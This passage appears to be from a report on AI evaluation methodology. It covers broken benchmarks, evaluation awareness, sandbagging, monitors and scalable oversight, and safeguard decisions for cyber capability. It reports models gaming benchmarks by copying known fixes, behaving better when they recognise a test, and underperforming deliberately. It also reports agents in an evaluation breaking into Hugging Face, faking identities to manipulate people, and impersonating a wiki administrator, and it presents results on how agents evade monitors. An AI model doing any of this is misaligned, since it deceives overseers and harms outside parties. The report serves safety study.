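OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two.

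If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix. Some models had also cheated by copying the correct fix from a project's record of past changes, and the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June for that reason.

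FrontierMath, whose problems typically take a specialist several hours, had even more errors. Experts who re-reviewed a random sample of the problems for Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total.

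Although expert mathematicians made the first estimate, it was too low by a factor of about eight. Checking a problem that takes hours to solve is difficult, and errors may have become easier to find partly because AI systems had become good enough to help. Evaluators should therefore expect a new and very hard benchmark to have a higher error rate than the first review suggests.

### Which faults lower scores and which raise them

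| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test insists on unstated details | A function must have a particular name | Lowers it |
| Test checks for work nobody requested | The description mentions one bug out of three | Lowers it |
| Answer key is wrong | A correct solution disagrees with the key | Lowers it |
| Automatic marker is too literal | It accepts "4" but not "$4.00" | Lowers it |
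| Test checks too little | An incomplete fix passes | Raises it |
| Answers were in the training data | The model recalls the original fix | Raises it |
| Answers are available during the test | The model copies from the project's history | Raises it |

The "$4.00" example comes from Stanford AI Lab, which has studied how to find faulty questions. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should worry most about faults that lower scores, because they can make a capable model look safe. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model should worry more about faults that raise scores.

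*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and reported a major fault in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The rate was 13 per cent in mathematics and 14 per cent in coding, but 42 per cent in benchmarks of safety and alignment, where answers are often open-ended and hard to mark. If these rates are right, overseers have the least reliable tests for some of the properties they most want to measure.

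When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, and some models changed rank. This suggests that the faults had lowered scores overall, though scores would also rise if the auditing agent had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones. The agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. Of its 24 reports, 58 per cent matched a known fault exactly, though some of the others may have been real faults that the maintainers had missed.

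The audits need checking too. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines audits that make small changes to a benchmark's questions to see whether the scores change. It identifies five kinds of error in the auditing software that can produce a false conclusion without leaving a trace in the published numbers.

Epoch AI has begun to publish reviews of other people's benchmarks as well as its own. According to Mantell and Stewart, it rated one benchmark in its October batch as verified and three as flawed. It had too little information to reach a verdict on four others.

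### Whether a sound test measures the right thing

A benchmark can have correct answers and fair marking but still not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed each benchmark's definition of its subject, choice of tasks, scoring method and justification for its claims.

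Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27 per cent, the designers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can distort the results. For example, an examination that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

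Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and benchmark design may have improved since.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labelled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should be similar, and should differ more from the ranking on a benchmark of something else.

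Capability benchmarks often failed the second part of this test. Model rankings on benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, were often as similar as rankings on benchmarks with the same label. This is consistent with a common factor behind the Epoch index, but it weakens the case for giving much weight to the separate scores in a capability profile. As with the Epoch index, however, some of the similarity may come from the wide range of models compared.

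Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so a developer could report a good result for "refusal" on one benchmark when another would have given a worse one. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so an apparent fall in bias may partly reflect better reasoning.

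### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or a conveniently timed temptation. Noticing these clues is not misconduct, and a model that missed them would be less capable. But evaluators have a problem if a model that notices them behaves differently from how it would in real use.

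The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Researchers can also ask a model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, but a model that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted. A third method is to look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany recognition, then suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes, although suppressing them may also affect other things.

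In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour had probably depended on recognising that it was being tested.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in a short preliminary test. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to make a formal assessment. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

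A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of propensity more directly than tests of capability. A model that recognises a test can choose not to steal a password, but recognising the test does not help it solve a mathematics problem that is beyond it. The danger in a capability test is that the model chooses not to do a task it could do.

### Explaining a low score

Suppose a model completes 4 out of 20 hacking tasks. It may have been unable to do the other 16, or the test may have elicited its abilities poorly, for example by using a harness that cuts the model off before it finishes. Changing the harness alone can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 or 15 per cent, depending on the model.

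The model may also have refused some of the tasks because its developer trained it not to help with hacking. If it refused 10 tasks and completed 4 of the 10 it attempted, its success rate was 20 per cent of all tasks but 40 per cent of those it attempted. It could be capable of completing anywhere from 4 to 14 of the tasks. A developer that counts refusals as failures is therefore measuring the effect of its safeguards as well as the model's capability. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting refusals separately and testing a version of the model without the refusal training, as long as they protect that version well.

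Finally, the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusal is usually visible in the transcript, but a deliberate failure may look like an ordinary mistake. If the low score came from poor elicitation, evaluators need a better harness, whereas deliberate underperformance would be evidence of misalignment and would cast doubt on the model's other low scores.

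### Checks for underperformance

Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning and the record of its actions. METR did this for its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, when OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, but found no strong evidence that the model was holding back on the time-horizon tasks. METR also relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training, which it couldn't verify.

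This check works only if the reasoning reveals what matters. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence about Astra than about Sol. People also can't read every transcript from a large test, and the models that read the rest can miss things.

Evaluators can compare results on related tasks without relying on the model's reasoning. If a model does well on ordinary programming and unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks that need the same skills, evaluators should find out why. The gap alone doesn't identify the cause. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. Faults in the benchmark are a more likely explanation for the low score than deliberate underperformance.

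Related tasks can also help show whether a score is too high. When Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a video game that came out nearly a decade ago, it worried that they knew the game from their training data, so it also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 17 per cent of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's, which suggests that its skill did not come only from prior knowledge. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, though, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

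Comparing a model's results across tasks does not reveal underperformance that is equal on all of them. The comparison also requires many tasks. If a model solves 12 of 20 tasks in one group and 8 of 20 in another, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

A third check compares test results with performance in real use. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that the automatic marker had passed, and concluded that maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. The test results therefore overstated how useful the fixes were. This doesn't show that the models couldn't have written better ones, because they weren't asked to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would be.

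Real use can also reveal an ability that a test missed, if users get results from the model that its evaluators never did. But this evidence arrives only after employees or the public have started using the model. It is least helpful for rare and dangerous abilities, because few users will try to exploit them and safeguards may block those who do. A developer that finds nothing with any of these checks has some reason to trust a low score. But the checks could all miss the same ability if the model consistently held back, left no sign of this in its reasoning and had not yet been used much outside tests.

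### When a test reaches real systems

A model can also do harm during a test. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

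The agents were therefore still trying to do well in the test when they attacked an outside company. The test was meant to measure their capabilities, but it also gave evidence of how they would behave, and the attack harmed people who had no part in the test.

Other agents have crossed similar boundaries. Moody (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. Some posed as the wiki's administrator, using a name with one Cyrillic letter. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word attributes human motives to software. The outside systems need these precautions whatever the agents' motives.

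Evaluators who test a capable model should isolate it from real systems, limit the credentials it can use, monitor it during the test and be able to stop it quickly. These precautions can make the results less informative. A test without internet access doesn't measure what the model could do online, and an obviously artificial network gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

The evaluators must also choose these safeguards before they know the result. If they wait for a test to show that a model can break out of its environment, the model may break out for the first time during that test. They have to rely on earlier versions, early results or the amount of training compute, and assume that the model may be more capable than these suggest. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it tightened its controls before it had finished assessing how dangerous the model was.

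## From a general score to a level of oversight

Evaluators often have to choose safeguards for a model before they have tested it for dangerous capabilities. A general score may be the best evidence they have at that point, but it helps only if it predicts specific dangers.

### General capability and hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

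They began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each one so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most:

*g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The single number *g* accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores among 26 chat models.

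Ren and colleagues compared *g* with scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these correlations as negative because it gives models higher scores for having less hazardous knowledge. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, which supports using compute as an early indicator.

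These correlations are high, but they leave room for large differences between similar models. If the relationship were linear, a correlation of 0.86 would mean a typical prediction error about half as large as the spread among all the models. As with the Epoch index, that spread was wide, because the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. In addition, WMDP tests what a model knows, and carrying out an attack takes more than knowledge.

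General capability was a poor guide to whether safeguards would hold. Scores on three tests of jailbreak resistance correlated with *g* at between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

### Two models with the same score

Anthropic's models provide a more recent test, which covers practical tasks as well as knowledge. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are statistically tied on the company's general index, and both are more capable than Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. Anthropic tested all three on hacking tasks with its usual safeguards switched off.

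ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and counts how many of 16 steps the model completes towards running code of its choice. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine. In OSS-Fuzz, the model must find a flaw in open-source software before exploiting it, and CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with several stages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
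|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average steps achieved, out of 16 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: attempts with some success, out of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

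An overseer who knew only that Opus 5 had caught up with Mythos 5 on the general index would have been right to order hacking tests. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill to general improvement.

But the score could not replace those tests. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much less likely to turn them into working attacks. Small differences in skill may compound over a long task. If an exploit has five stages, a model that succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time will complete 59 per cent of its attempts, while one that succeeds at each stage 80 per cent of the time will complete 33 per cent. The interval for each general score is also at least 8 points wide, which is too imprecise to show that the two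 models are equal. Mythos 5 may be somewhat more capable overall.

Results differ even among the hacking tests. The UK's AISI tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended businesses. On one harder network, Opus 5 got a step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The two models need similar precautions if the main concern is attacks on small businesses, but Mythos 5 needs stricter ones if the main concern is new browser exploits.

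A general score and short specific tests can both miss a difference between models that appears in longer work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar general scores, and Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but they were part of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing novel weapons.

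### How far open models trail

Overseers also use general scores to estimate when a dangerous ability will become widely available. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

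Epoch AI measures this gap on both its general index and its cybersecurity index. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any open-weight model on the cybersecurity index, at 160. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led overall with 171. GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

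Open models therefore seem to be further behind in hacking than in general capability, but the comparison is weak because one figure is an average over several months and the other is for a single model in October. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some cyber scores come from only a few tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern in an earlier model, GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A defender who used the general lag to plan for attacks would have expected two more months to prepare than the hacking result allowed.

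The choice of tests can also hide a gap in capability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 92.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 per cent of the possible steps and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. GPQA is nearly saturated, so it could not show how much stronger Mythos Preview was.

Being months behind also doesn't make a model safe. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

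### The gap between overseer and system

Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, so the overseer's capability matters as well as the system's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They rated both players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is

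p = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 per cent chance, and a system rated 400 points higher cuts this to about 9 per cent.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more capability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however capable they are.

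The line's slope can differ between the two roles. In four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that oversight would succeed when the system's general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
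| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the overseer only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | Helps both sides, the system more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time.

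All four figures assume that the overseer can work in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general capability, and the game favours neither side. The overseer then has a 9 per cent chance of success across a 400-point gap in one stage, but only about 6 per cent in two stages of 200 points. If the game instead gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, the chance is 76 per cent in one stage and 83 per cent in two. Working in stages therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer.

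The estimated chance of success usually falls as the gap in general capability widens, but it also depends on the task. An overseer can improve this chance by choosing a form of supervision in which catching a problem is easier than hiding one. Engels and colleagues told the models to play deceptive roles in simplified games and calculated the results for several stages from single-stage games, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

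METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested a setup closer to the monitoring companies do. An AI agent worked on a software task while trying to complete a second task unnoticed, and another model, the monitor, read the record of its actions. METR set each monitor's alarm so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent runs, then counted how often the agent completed the second task without being flagged.

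Monitors caught more when their own time horizons were longer and less when the agents' were longer. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded. This agrees with the general idea of Engels and colleagues, who used a different measure of capability.

Monitors also did better when they could read the model's reasoning. They caught GPT-5 in 80 per cent of its successful attempts when they could read its reasoning, compared with 52 per cent when it was hidden. The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the monitors saw only a summary of its reasoning. An overseer can therefore partly compensate for a weak monitor by letting it read the model's reasoning, provided that reasoning stays informative.

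METR calls these results early. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to hide what they were doing. Agents trained to do so might evade the same monitors more often.

### A worked decision

This example uses invented numbers to show how a developer might use a general score. The developer is worried that its models could carry out a cyberattack without expert help. In past tests, the least capable model that could do this scored 165 on a general index. The developer is deciding whether to run a costly hacking test on a new model now or wait six months for the next scheduled one.

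It expects further training and better tools to raise the model's score by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the best models on Epoch AI's index. It also adds a margin of 5 points, because a model can be better at hacking than its general score suggests. It can wait only if

*U* + *gt* + *m* < *T*

where *U* is the upper end of the score's interval, *g* is the yearly growth, *t* is the time to the next test in years, *m* is the margin and *T* is the threshold of 165.

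| Model | Score and interval | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 (145 to 151) | 151 + 7 + 5 = 163 | Can wait |
| B | 156 (152 to 160) | 160 + 7 + 5 = 172 | Test now |

Model B's score is 9 points below the threshold, so a developer who ignored the interval and the expected growth would have skipped the test. Monthly testing would not change the decision, because the total would still be about 166.

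Model A can skip the costly test but still needs others. Similarly, Anthropic's policy for models that don't advance the frontier lets it omit expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic still ran several hacking tests on Opus 5, although it considered the model no more capable overall than one it had already released.

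The calculation for Model A also depends on assumptions that may not hold. The threshold comes from the few models that the developer has tested, and the next one might become dangerous at a score of 155. If Model A was trained specifically on hacking, a 5-point margin could be far too small. The developer should then run the test whatever the general score.

Access can change the result too. If the developer planned to publish Model A's weights, it could not withdraw the model after a bad result in six months, so it would have to allow for improvements that other people might make over a longer period. With a year's growth, the total would become 151 + 14 + 5 = 170, and Model A would need the hacking test before release.

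Suppose the developer now removes Model B's refusal training and tests the model on 20 realistic attacks, and it completes none of them. This is encouraging, but a model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty. If the harness was good and related tests give similar results, the developer could use its ordinary safeguards and test again before the next major update.

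If Model B instead completes 6 of the 20, the safeguards should depend on who will use it and what it can access. For a chat assistant without tools, the main danger is that users will ask for help with attacks, so the developer needs filters and account monitoring. An agent that can run code and use the internet might carry out an attack itself, so it also needs isolation, restricted credentials and human approval for risky actions. Publishing the weights would be hard to justify, because users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards.

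The developer must consider a model's propensity to misbehave separately from its general score. Suppose that in 2 of 1,000 trial sessions with staff, Model B used credentials without permission. If it later ran 5,000 sessions a day with similar access, the developer should expect about 10 such incidents a day. These would be unacceptable even if Model B had a lower general score. A perfect record in a test would not rule them out, because the model might have recognised the test.

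The pattern of failures affects how much human review a model needs. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If nearly all of Model B's violations happened when a login had expired, the developer could block access at that point and have people review those sessions. If the violations had no pattern, the developer would have to monitor every session or withhold the credentials.
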